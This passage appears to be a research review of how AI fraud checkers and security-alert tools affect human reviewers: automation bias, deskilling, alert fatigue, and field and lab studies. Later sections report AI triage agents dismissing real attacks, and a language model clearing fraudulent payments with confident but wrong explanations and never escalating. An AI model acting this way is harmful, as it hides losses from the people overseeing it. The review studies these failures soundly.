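In the bottom row, the company pays fewer than half as many frauds as before but loses about 40% more money. A manager who counted only the number of frauds would call the checker a success. With these numbers, the checker reduces losses as long as approvers still catch at least 35% of the frauds it misses. The critic's case is therefore strongest for companies whose approvers used to be good at stopping large, unusual frauds that their model often misses.

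### Loss of skill

A complacent approver can start checking again at any time, but one who has lost the skill of spotting fraud, or never acquired it, would check and not know what was wrong. This lack of skill takes longer to develop than complacency. A clerk who has handled a dozen fake invoices learns how they tend to differ from real ones, while a clerk who joined after the checker was introduced may not have seen any. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training*, found that people became more sensitive to phishing emails when they met them more often in training. If practice builds the skill, a checker that removes most frauds leaves approvers with little practice.

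The most direct evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. AI software can now mark possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 study that Sánchez reviews, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced this software. They compared colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

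The result could have other explanations. The researchers didn't randomly assign procedures to the two periods, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the season may have mattered. The study also covered only a few months in one country. Sánchez treats the study as an early signal and notes that it can't show whether any loss lasts.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

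| | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it and made no significant difference to the experienced ones. Neither group's results differed significantly between the first phase and the last. Among the experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better.

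The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Trainees also had time to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients during the months when researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. A doctor who relies on AI one day may search less thoroughly without it the next, but recover after working without it for a while.

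That would do little to reassure a company that intends to keep its checker. The Polish arrangement is closer to a payment department where a model screens ordinary supplier invoices but an urgent wire bypasses the usual system. An approver used to screened payments would then have to judge an unscreened one, possibly while on the phone with someone claiming to be the chief executive.

### Experts doing their own jobs

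The main objection to this case is that many of the people in automation bias experiments had little reason to check anything. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews studies where AI helped people analyse data, and lists nine that found automation bias and four that did not. The count is rough, because the list of nine includes one study twice and the paper's breakdown of that list adds up to ten, but most of the studies listed found automation bias.

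Five of the studies that found automation bias recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. These workers judged matters in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more recruited people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks that weren't part of their work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Three tested experts on tasks from their own jobs and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no automation bias also tested experts on realistic tasks.

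Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that a lack of incentive to review the AI's recommendations could explain much of the bias. But they were comparing studies that differed in more than their participants. Most of the studies that found automation bias asked for predictions about the future, which are harder and may push people to rely on the AI. Expertise doesn't fully protect people either, since even the very experienced mammogram readers were right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

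Experts can also gain far more from AI than they lose to automation bias. BrainFacts describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, and automation bias caused almost half of the remaining errors, or less than 2% of all readings. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, screening with AI support found 80.5% of breast cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading by two people. The Swedish result carries more weight than the small experiments because the radiologists were examining real patients and the researchers also counted cancers that appeared after the screening.

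The worst laboratory figures are therefore a poor guide to how paid approvers will perform. Approvers know their work better than an online volunteer knows criminal justice, and they may lose their jobs over a bad wire transfer. But a late payment brings a complaint within days, while a careless approval usually has no consequences. An approver with a hundred payments to release before the bank's cut-off time has much the same reason to hurry as a worker on Mechanical Turk.

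Approvers also differ in what they know about a payment. If Ziadeh and Knoche are right about expertise and motivation, automation bias should be weakest in the manager who ordered the packaging and strongest in the colleague who releases the batch. That colleague has little knowledge to check the model's output against, and is the last person in the company who can stop the payment.

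## Do professional fraud reviewers decide better when they see a model's score?

Two experiments have tested this on professional fraud analysts doing their usual work. In both, the same three analysts reviewed real card payments to a large online retailer, sometimes with a model's score and sometimes without it. The experiments predate 2025, but a limited search found no more direct evidence and no later field or laboratory study of bank or accounts-payable staff.

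The score made the analysts less accurate in the earlier experiment and more accurate in the later one. In both, they decided faster with the score but did not catch significantly more fraud.

The retailer uses its AI checker to approve or decline some payments automatically, and also shows its score to people. The model rates each payment from 0 to 1,000. The payments used in the experiments were made in the autumn of 2019, when the system approved everything below 500 (82% of payments) and declined everything above 617 (3%). Analysts reviewed the payments in between, plus some that the retailer's own rules picked out.

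### When half the payments were fraudulent

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, ran their experiment in three stages. The analysts first saw only the details of each payment, such as the shipping address, the billing email and the time since the last transaction, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation of the score as well. The analysts could only accept or decline each payment. Every payment came from the doubtful range, and the researchers picked the sample so that about half were frauds.

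| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Details, score and LIME explanation | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter explanation | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Details, score and SHAP explanation | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

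With the score, the analysts were barely more accurate than a coin toss. They also took a quarter less time.

The researchers counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 10% of the time, which is more lenient than the usual 5%. The time saving was significant by either standard (*p* < 0.01), but the loss of accuracy was significant only by the lenient one (*p* = 0.08). The changes in catch rate and false alarm rate were not significant by either. The catch rates are based on 33 of 92 frauds caught without the score and 26 of 104 with it. At the rate without the score, the analysts would have caught about 37 of those 104, or about 11 more than they did.

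The analysts also agreed with one another less often when they saw the score. On the payments that all three reviewed, any two of them agreed 77% of the time without the score and 63% with it. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, fell from 0.41 to −0.02. This is odd, because three people who defer to the same number should agree more. Jesus and colleagues suspect that the shared set, roughly 25 payments per stage, was too small to be reliable.

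Most of these researchers worked at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud detection software, so they had no commercial reason to want this result.

### When 15% of the payments were fraudulent

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues made the experiment more like the analysts' daily work. They kept the share of fraud at 15%, its actual level among the doubtful payments. They also let the analysts escalate a payment, as in their real job, to a senior colleague who does more research or contacts the customer. Each condition had 500 payments, and no analyst reviewed a payment they had seen before.

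| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Escalated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| With SHAP explanation | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter explanation | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME explanation | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
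| With random explanation | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant explanation | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

This time the score raised accuracy by almost 6 points (*p* = 0.03). The analysts declined fewer payments and approved more, and most of the improvement came from turning away fewer honest customers. They also escalated less than half as often (*p* = 0.003) and took 28 seconds less per payment (*p* = 0.0001).

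The catch rate barely differed between conditions (48.6% and 49.3%), a gap of less than one fraud out of about 75 in each. But with so few frauds, the margin of error is about 16 points in either direction, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect of the score, good or bad.

Accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is uncommon. If 15% of payments are fraudulent, someone who approves every payment catches no fraud but is right 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than the analysts achieved in any row of the table.

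### Percent dollar regret

For this reason, Amarasinghe and colleagues judged the analysts mainly by *percent dollar regret*, which is the revenue the retailer lost through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what it would have earned if every decision had been right.

The measure includes the cost of each kind of mistake. Because customers tend to come back, the researchers valued an honest purchase at the sale itself plus three times as much in later business. If an analyst declines an honest purchase, the retailer has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later business, so the expected cost is 0.5 + (0.1 × 3), or 0.8 times the payment. After talking to the analysts, the researchers set the cost of a missed fraud at three times the payment, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraudsters.

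Suppose analysts review 100 payments of $100 each, and 15 are fraudulent. The 85 honest purchases are worth $400 each to the retailer, or $34,000 in all. Declining an honest purchase costs $80, and missing a fraud costs $300. The first two rows below use error rates close to those in the experiment.

| | Honest payments declined | Frauds missed | Accuracy | Cost of mistakes | Percent dollar regret |
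|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 16 | 8 | 76% | $3,680 | 10.8% |
| With the score | 10 | 8 | 82% | $3,200 | 9.4% |
| Approving everything | 0 | 15 | 85% | $4,500 | 13.2% |

With the score, reviewers make six fewer mistakes, which raises accuracy by six points but saves only $480, because these mistakes cost $80 each. Catching two more frauds would have saved $600 while raising accuracy by only two points. Approving everything is the most accurate of the three policies and also the most expensive.

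In the experiment, percent dollar regret was 9.5% without the score and 8.9% with it. The difference was not significant. The researchers repeated the calculation with other cost assumptions, including missed frauds that cost from one to six times the payment, and found no significant difference under any of them.

The two mistakes differ much more in severity for the food manufacturer, where a false alarm means a phone call and a missed fraud means losing $48,000. A checker that only reduced false alarms would save the manufacturer some staff time but do little about its fraud losses.

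### What explanations added

A score alone gives an analyst no reason to believe or doubt it, so both experiments tested three common methods of explaining scores: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter. Each estimates how much every detail of a payment raised or lowered the score. The analysts saw the six details with the largest effect, in red if they suggested fraud and in green if they suggested the opposite.

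The explanation methods often disagreed about the same payment. Jesus and colleagues found that LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5% of the details they listed, and that one detail appeared in 90% of LIME's explanations. Whether an analyst reads that the delivery address raised the score may therefore depend as much on the method as on the payment.

Reviewers did not do significantly better with explanations than with the score alone in either experiment. In the 2021 experiment, accuracy was 5 to 9 points higher with explanations, but the difference could easily have been chance. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore overstate how far the two experiments disagree on this point when they say, in a 2024 version of the later paper, that the 2021 team attributed a significant gain in accuracy to explanations.

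In the 2022 experiment, explanations slowed the analysts down, by about 16 seconds with SHAP and 14 with TreeInterpreter. The analysts said they were sure of 12% of their decisions without the score, 24% with it, and between 27% and 36% when they also had an explanation. They were most confident and most accurate with LIME, but also had the highest percent dollar regret, at 11.6%. The differences in regret were not significant, but they don't suggest that the extra confidence was justified.

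The two placebo conditions are the most informative. In one, the "explanation" listed details that the researchers had chosen at random. In the other, it listed details with no bearing on fraud, such as the number of cents in the price or the length of the customer's email address. The analysts rated the information much worse in these conditions than when they had no explanation, but their results were about the same as with the real explanations.

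One reason may be that the analysts had learned to skip the explanations. The placebo explanations, which were irrelevant, came last, and one analyst said in an interview that explanations that made no sense were easy to ignore, which sped up the work. Another read and double-checked every explanation. The catch rate was about 10 points lower with the real explanations than with the score alone, and almost 20 points lower with the placebos. These differences were also not significant, but the figures don't support adding explanations to catch more fraud.

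Newer systems explain scores in sentences. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. Its analysts found charts of the model's reasoning slow to interpret. When a language model turned the same information into a short summary, they said they could decide sooner whether an alert needed a closer look. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals also rated explanations written as a connected story higher than lists of details.

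These are opinions about explanations, and the retailer's analysts also liked explanations that did not help them. A written summary may well be better than six coloured bars, because it can point to a fact that the analyst can check. Testing that would require counting the frauds that analysts catch with and without the summary. Gonzalez and Amo have planned a fraud-detection experiment that will vary a model's accuracy and whether it comes with explanations, but the experiment is designed to measure trust.

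### Why the two experiments disagree

The share of fraud is the most likely cause. The percentages in the 2021 experiment imply that the analysts declined 25% of payments without the score and 22% with it. In the 2022 experiment they declined 22% without it and 17% with it. They declined roughly the same share whether half the payments were frauds or only 15%, presumably because they were used to the retailer's normal traffic. Someone who declines a quarter of payments when half are fraudulent can catch at most half the frauds, however good their judgement is.

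The unusual mix could also have made the score misleading. A payment with a 15% chance of fraud in the retailer's ordinary queue had about a 50% chance in the 2021 sample, because the researchers had selected so many frauds. If the score still reflected the ordinary risk, it was too low, and an analyst who trusted it would have approved too many payments. That would explain a lower catch rate but not why the analysts also declined more honest payments, so it is at best part of the answer.

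The option to escalate also matters. In 2021, analysts who could not decide had to guess. In 2022, they could pass the payment to a senior colleague, who the researchers assumed would always be right.

Some of the disagreement may be chance. The 2021 experiment had at most 200 payments in each of the two relevant conditions, and its loss of accuracy would not have met the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. The 2022 experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and closer to real work. Both are consistent with a score that does little to improve the catch rate, which matters most to a company worried about large frauds.

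### Efficiency or less scrutiny

The faster decisions may be a good sign. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the same signals as the analysts, so the score helps them reach the same conclusion sooner. In their experiment, the analysts caught about as many frauds as before, turned away fewer honest customers and needed less help. If reviewing a payment takes 51 seconds instead of 79, the same team can review about 50% more payments in the same time.

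The time saved in 2022 is partial evidence that the analysts kept examining payments when they could see a score. The average payment took 28 seconds less, but about 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations. The researchers added ten minutes for every escalation to account for the senior colleague's work, which comes to about 35 seconds per payment at an escalation rate of 5.9% and about 13 at 2.2%. The analysts' own time fell only from about 44 seconds to 38.

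In the 2021 experiment, there were no escalations, and the whole 15-second saving came from analysts spending less time on their own examination. This was also the experiment in which accuracy fell. We would expect this pattern if a score does harm when it replaces the analysts' own examination, but two comparisons with three people can't establish that.

In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers missed more errors when they were told that errors were rare, though the reviewers appear to have been AI models rather than people. Some were told that 3% of the drafts they were checking contained mistakes, when the true rate was 30%. They looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Reviewers who were given the true rate looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure got through. Believing the false rate saved 21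 minutes of checking per draft but added an average of 135 minutes of later repairs. Reviewers who looked up a relevant record always corrected the mistake, so the harm came entirely from failing to check the records.

By that standard, the fall in escalations is the more worrying part of the 2022 result. When a case was escalated, somebody might contact the customer and get evidence that didn't come from a fraudster. For the packaging supplier's invoice, the equivalent is the phone call about the new bank account. If a score makes an approver feel sure enough to skip that call, the payment goes through without the control that treasury staff rate most highly.

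Still, the analysts' confidence doesn't seem to have led the retailer's team to make worse decisions. Percent dollar regret counts every escalated payment as a correct decision, so it should have risen if the analysts had started approving frauds they would otherwise have escalated. It fell slightly. For card purchases, then, the evidence better supports the efficiency explanation. For large supplier payments, approving one fraud that somebody would otherwise have escalated could cost more than years of saved time are worth. With about 75 frauds per condition, the experiment could easily have missed such a small increase in approved frauds.

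### What three analysts cannot show

The retailer had only three analysts available for this work, which is too few to represent the profession. The researchers checked statistically that the time savings in 2022 didn't come from one unusually fast person, but they couldn't test whether, for example, beginners and veterans respond differently to a score.

The analysts also all went through the conditions in the same order: payment details first, then the score, then the explanations. By the time they saw a score, they had more practice at the task, which could have produced some of the gain in 2022. They may also have been more bored, which could have produced some of the loss in 2021. Randomly mixing payments with and without a score would have avoided this problem.

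A more serious gap, for the question of complacency, is that the analysts saw only payments with middling scores. The classic case of automation bias is trusting a confident score that is wrong, such as a very low fraud score on a redirected invoice. This retailer's system would have approved that payment before an analyst could see it, so the experiments can't show whether a professional would overrule such a score.

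The experiment was also too short to show how the analysts' habits change as they work with the score. They said afterwards that their real job includes regular feedback on their mistakes, which the experiment lacked. One found the experiment much less stressful than live work because there were fewer payments to review. Feedback might teach people when to distrust a score, while a heavier workload might lead them to rely on it.

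These analysts were also better placed to catch fraud than many approvers, because reviewing payments was their whole job. They could see the customer's history, location and addresses, which is far more than the colleague who releases the manufacturer's weekly batch sees.

### Why there is so little data on real reviewers

Companies that screen payments record thousands of analysts' decisions, but Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* why these records are hard to learn from. Analysts review only a small share of payments, perhaps 5%, and the model picks the hardest ones for them, so their record is weak evidence of how they would do on the rest. Usually only one analyst reviews each payment, because five analysts checking the same cases would get through a fifth as many as they would separately. When an analyst declines a payment, it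 never goes through, so the company may never find out whether it was fraudulent.

Researchers have used simulations to fill the gap. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) found only two public datasets of real people's decisions suited to research on dividing cases between a model and a team, one on chest X-rays and one on offensive tweets. So they built a fraud dataset from a million artificial applications to open bank accounts, with the decisions of 50 simulated analysts.

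A program produces each decision by starting from the correct answer and reversing it with some probability. That probability depends on the details of the application and, for many of the simulated analysts, on the model's score. One group, which the researchers call "model agreeing", follows the score especially closely.

FiFAR is useful for testing how to assign cases to a team whose members have different strengths and limited time. It can't show how much real analysts follow a score, because the researchers simulated the analysts and chose how strongly the score influenced them. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) also uses simulated expert decisions on fraud. Kesgin (2026), in *HCCD-DS v2*, criticizes most public benchmarks for testing only a model's output and leaving out the person who acts on it, but the benchmark proposed there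 also uses simulated people.

The closest later experiments on real professionals involve auditors. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) describes one with 173 participants. Each read a scenario in which an analytical test had found a sign of possible fraud in a company's sales figures. Of those told they had developed the test themselves, 54% said more work was needed and took the matter to their boss or the company's management. Of those who had inherited the test from a colleague, only 26% said more work was needed. A memo describing how the colleague had built the test raised that figure to 34%.

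Most approvers will be in the same position as the auditors who inherited a test, because their company or its bank will have bought the AI checker from a vendor. The auditors were responding to a written scenario, with no money at stake, so the percentages may not apply to payments. But Gies Business (2026), the University of Illinois business school, reports a related problem from two other experiments. Auditors who felt that AI threatened the value of their skills discounted good advice that drew on it. An AI checker can therefore flag a fraud correctly but fail to stop it if the person who receives the warning doesn't act on it.

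## Do automated alerts tire reviewers out or relieve them?

Reviewers who have seen many false or trivial alerts may also pay less attention to new ones and ignore a correct warning. This is called alert fatigue. The same AI checker can cause both alert fatigue and complacency if staff come to distrust its warnings but assume that any payment it doesn't flag is legitimate.

Most of the research comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computer systems for intrusions. Their analysts receive automated alerts and decide which ones need investigation, a job they call triage.

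### What false flags teach a reviewer

In the invented company, about 1 flagged payment in 57 is fraudulent, a share known as the checker's precision. A reviewer who released every flagged payment without looking would be right 98% of the time and would have a 17% chance of seeing no fraud in 100 flags. A proper check takes half an hour and nearly always finds that the supplier is honest. Skipping it saves that time immediately, while a missed fraud may not be discovered until much later.

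Many of these flags correctly match a suspicious pattern that has a legitimate explanation. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which draws on interviews with 21 practitioners from seven security operations centres, calls these "benign triggers" and distinguishes them from false alarms. One customer sold a product called a "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm.

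A flag on a packaging supplier that really has changed banks is also a benign trigger, because the account is new but the change is legitimate. A model that got better at spotting new accounts would raise just as many of these flags.

The 99% in the study's title is one analyst's estimate. In a separate questionnaire with 20 respondents, one estimated that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another estimated 50 in 200. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 publications, cites one large operation where about 0.01% of alerts related to true attacks.

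The 0.01% figure comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, more than nine people could read, and from 2020 a router handled some automatically, so the figure doesn't describe what an analyst sees. It also leaves out failed attacks, which accounted for at least 27% of alerts, whereas a payment reviewer would count a flag on a failed fraud attempt as a success.

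Even with so many alerts, the team couldn't have detected 4 of the 11 successful attacks in that period from network alerts.

In interviews with 18 security staff, Kokulu and colleagues found that some analysts don't see false alarms as a serious problem, a finding both Alahmadi's and Yang's teams acknowledge. Part of the disagreement may be over definitions, since an analyst may not count a benign trigger (an alert correctly set off by legitimate activity) as a false alarm.

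### How security analysts cope

In their survey, Ndichu and colleagues list three ways analysts cope with poor alerts: suppressing whole categories, skimming by severity, and relying too much on the tool's severity rating. In payments, the equivalents would be exempting a supplier from flags, opening only the highest-scoring payments, and releasing a payment because its score is moderate. The survey's source for all three habits is a study by Alahmadi and colleagues, which only partly supports them.

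In the questionnaire, 47% of respondents said they processed alerts by severity rating. This doesn't show that they skimmed alerts, but a reviewer who starts with the highest scores and runs out of time never reaches the lowest. The interviews suggest that analysts trusted tools too little rather than too much. They had little respect for alarms that came without a reason, and more for alarms they had designed themselves.

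The interviewees described regular reviews to suppress noisy alerts, which is more selective than a blanket ban. But *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of detection rules, reports that suppressions accumulate and persist. If a company exempts a supplier after one honest change of bank account, the exemption may still be in force when a criminal takes over the supplier's mailbox.

In 2013, the retailer Target's new detection software correctly flagged malware, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alert to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Target's staff had also switched off a function that could have deleted the malware automatically, and the attackers stole customers' card data. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alert. That is plausible, but it doesn't prove that fatigue was the cause.

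There is little direct evidence that fatigue makes analysts less accurate. The survey treats a fall in accuracy during a shift as one sign of fatigue, but the evidence it cites is analysts' impressions rather than their error rates.

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) measured accuracy by asking 12 analysts at a European security operations centre (SOC) to judge six real cases and explain their answers. The analysts gave the right verdict 83% of the time but a correct explanation only 39% of the time. The study didn't test fatigue, but its results suggest that a reviewer can have a good record without knowing why most flags are harmless. That reviewer may struggle with a fraud that looks like a familiar false alarm.

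### The burden in financial crime work

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) cites an estimate that false positives take up about 27% of financial crime teams' hours. The estimate comes from Nasdaq Verafin, which sells software to fight financial crime. Figures for these teams often come from companies that sell such products.

The estimate gives a rough idea of the time burden, but it comes from a vendor, which has a reason to make that burden look large. It also covers financial crime teams in general rather than payment approvers, and it measures time spent without showing whether reviewers missed more fraud.

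### AI-drafted reports at a university

A company can reduce the burden on reviewers by raising fewer bad alerts or by sorting alerts better afterwards. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) attributes much of analysts' unnecessary work to imprecise detection rules. It repeats the criticism that machine-learning triage is an "end of pipe" solution, because it sorts alerts without changing the rules that produce them.

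Sorting alerts can still save a lot of work. In one study that Ndichu and colleagues review, a system called DeepCASE reduced analysts' workload by more than 90%. But they found few studies that had tested such systems with analysts in real operations.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in a large university's security operations centre. Over 14 months, two of the researchers worked there as analysts and helped build an AI assistant, the Companion. It looks up the evidence on an alert and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action, but it can't close a ticket or change any system. In the last four months, experienced analysts could choose to use it on live tickets. The researchers examined 108 of those tickets, 100 of them from just three analysts.

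The analysts used all or part of the draft text in 91% of their final reports. Of the three main users, one said it saved half their time, another said about 40%, and the third said ten minutes per ticket. The researchers summarise these estimates as a saving of 30% to 50%.

The time records support this only loosely, because nobody timed the analysts without the Companion. One analyst had estimated 15 minutes for a usual ticket and took a median of 7.6 minutes with the Companion. Another had estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, and took a median of 20.6 minutes. The second analyst may have saved no time, or may have used the Companion mostly for complex tickets. The recorded times also include interruptions, so they may understate the saving.

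### Good drafts or light checking

High reuse of the drafts is reassuring if the analysts checked them and found them sound, but worrying if they pasted them in unread. The verdicts are better evidence of which happened than the text is. The published counts imply the following breakdown.

| Verdict in the draft | Drafts | Analyst was less concerned | Analyst agreed | Analyst was more concerned |
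|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | – | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 8 | 22 | – |
| Total | 108 | 34 | 72 | 2 |

The analysts clearly read many of the drafts, because they changed a third of the verdicts and deleted the recommended action from 34 reports. But almost all of their verdict changes were towards less concern, and they accepted every draft that called an alert benign.

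In seven cases, the draft labelled the alert malicious but the analyst closed it as benign. One was a clear AI error. The alert mentioned a piece of malware as background, and the draft treated it as present on the computer under investigation. Banstola and colleagues regard the other six as judgement calls. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked the traffic.

Local knowledge explains many of the other changes. Of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as benign, 15 concerned the same web tunnelling service, which students at the university often use. A tired analyst would have closed these alerts too. To distinguish local knowledge from fatigue, someone who didn't know the analysts' verdicts would have to establish which alerts were really attacks.

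Other evidence also suggests that analysts were careful. They hardly used the Companion until it attached screenshots of its sources. Their use rose from 1.4% of tickets in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four, although the Companion also improved in other ways during that time. One analyst caught an invented web address by asking where it had come from. Still, on 91 of the 108 tickets, analysts sent no message after their opening request. Analysts can use a screenshot to confirm that a search result is real, but not that the Companion ran the right searches.

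The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the same analysts would have caught more or fewer attacks without the Companion. The analysts chose which tickets to give it, and managers gave access only to experienced staff. The analysts were also using an unofficial tool at their own risk, which Banstola and colleagues say probably made them more careful. By the last two weeks, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

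The study is good evidence that analysts will use well-designed drafts, and fair evidence that the drafts save time. It provides little evidence about missed attacks, which would most likely be among the 38 alerts that both the Companion and the analyst classified as benign. A company running a similar trial on payments could randomly assign flagged payments to AI-assisted or unassisted review, then have someone else recheck a sample of the released payments.

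### When AI closes the alert

AI can relieve reviewers far more by closing harmless alerts itself, but any attack it closes may get no further review. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues measured this risk in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), using 1,247 alerts from a replay of four days of network activity. Of these alerts, 225 related to a staged attack. They first compared five common ways of using a language model to investigate an alert, from a single pass to repeated checks of its own answer. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so newer models may do better.

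The best of the five missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%. All five missed the same 26. Escalating every alert that at least one of them escalated would have caught the other 199, but analysts would have received 342 alerts, 143 of them harmless.

Many of the misses followed searches that returned nothing. One method dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when they found some. An empty result may only mean the search was wrong. Similarly, a lack of complaints about a bank account opened last week is little evidence that it is safe.

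Self-checking made things worse. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions on review but changed 79 right ones into errors.

The researchers then designed a method, AIDA, to avoid these failures. One AI agent gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. A second challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third makes the decision or asks for more evidence. AIDA requires a more thorough investigation to dismiss an alert than to escalate it.

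AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and caught 23 of the 26 that all five earlier methods had missed. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the earlier methods, but only about 12 of the roughly 230 alerts it sent were false.

If these error rates applied to the invented company's 1,018 flagged payments, 18 of them fraudulent, the result would be as follows.

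| | Flags a reviewer sees | Frauds among them | Frauds the AI closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI triage | 1,018 | 18 | 0 |
| Best of the first five methods | about 12 | about 11 | about 7 |
| AIDA | about 29 | about 17 | fewer than 1 |

Either method would cure alert fatigue, since most of the remaining flags would be real. But the first method would also discard 7 of the 18 frauds that the checker had caught. A reviewer who saw only its output would think the flags were excellent and couldn't tell that any frauds had been discarded.

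AIDA probably would not match these rates on payments. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two alert types that no harmless activity in the sample had triggered. A simple rule that escalated those two types would have beaten AIDA, catching all 220 with no false alarms. Flagged payments are harder to separate, because an honest change of bank account can look the same as a fraudulent one. However, AIDA still did well in a second scenario with more varied attacks, where it missed 1 of 20.

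Sharma tested AI triage on artificial payment data, with less success. A language model investigated 60 payments that a fraud classifier had scored as doubtful, half of them fraudulent. It had access to the score, the payment details, the accounts' connections and similar past cases. It classified 39 payments correctly, while a cut-off of 0.5 on the classifier's score classified 43 correctly.

The model overruled the classifier eight times, each time to clear a payment the classifier had marked as fraud. Six of those payments were fraudulent, including a withdrawal of 411,566.70 to an account that had started empty and had received money from nine senders. The model identified the suspicious pattern but cleared the withdrawal because the payment resembled a legitimate past case more closely than a fraudulent one.

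Sharma found that the model gave a coherent explanation even when its verdict was wrong. It could have passed a case to a person, but never did. The study tested one older model, Llama 3.3 70B, on sixty cases, so it can't establish how well current AI would do. But it shows why a company should compare an AI investigator with the plain score before letting the AI close flags.

### Confirming every alert

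*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) uses a simulation to argue that having a person confirm every alert before anyone acts on it can reduce detection. In the simulation, an automated system flags 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts review some of the flags, confirming 90% of the real attacks and 5% of the false alarms. The system acts on the remaining flags automatically.

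If *p* is the share of flags that analysts review, the share of attacks stopped is 0.984 × [0.9*p* + (1 − *p*)], and the share of harmless events wrongly acted on is 0.143 × [0.05*p* + (1 − *p*)]. Raising *p* from 12% to 100% cuts the share of harmless events wrongly acted on from 0.126 to 0.007. It also cuts the share of attacks stopped from 0.971 to 0.885, because analysts dismiss one in ten of the real attacks they review.

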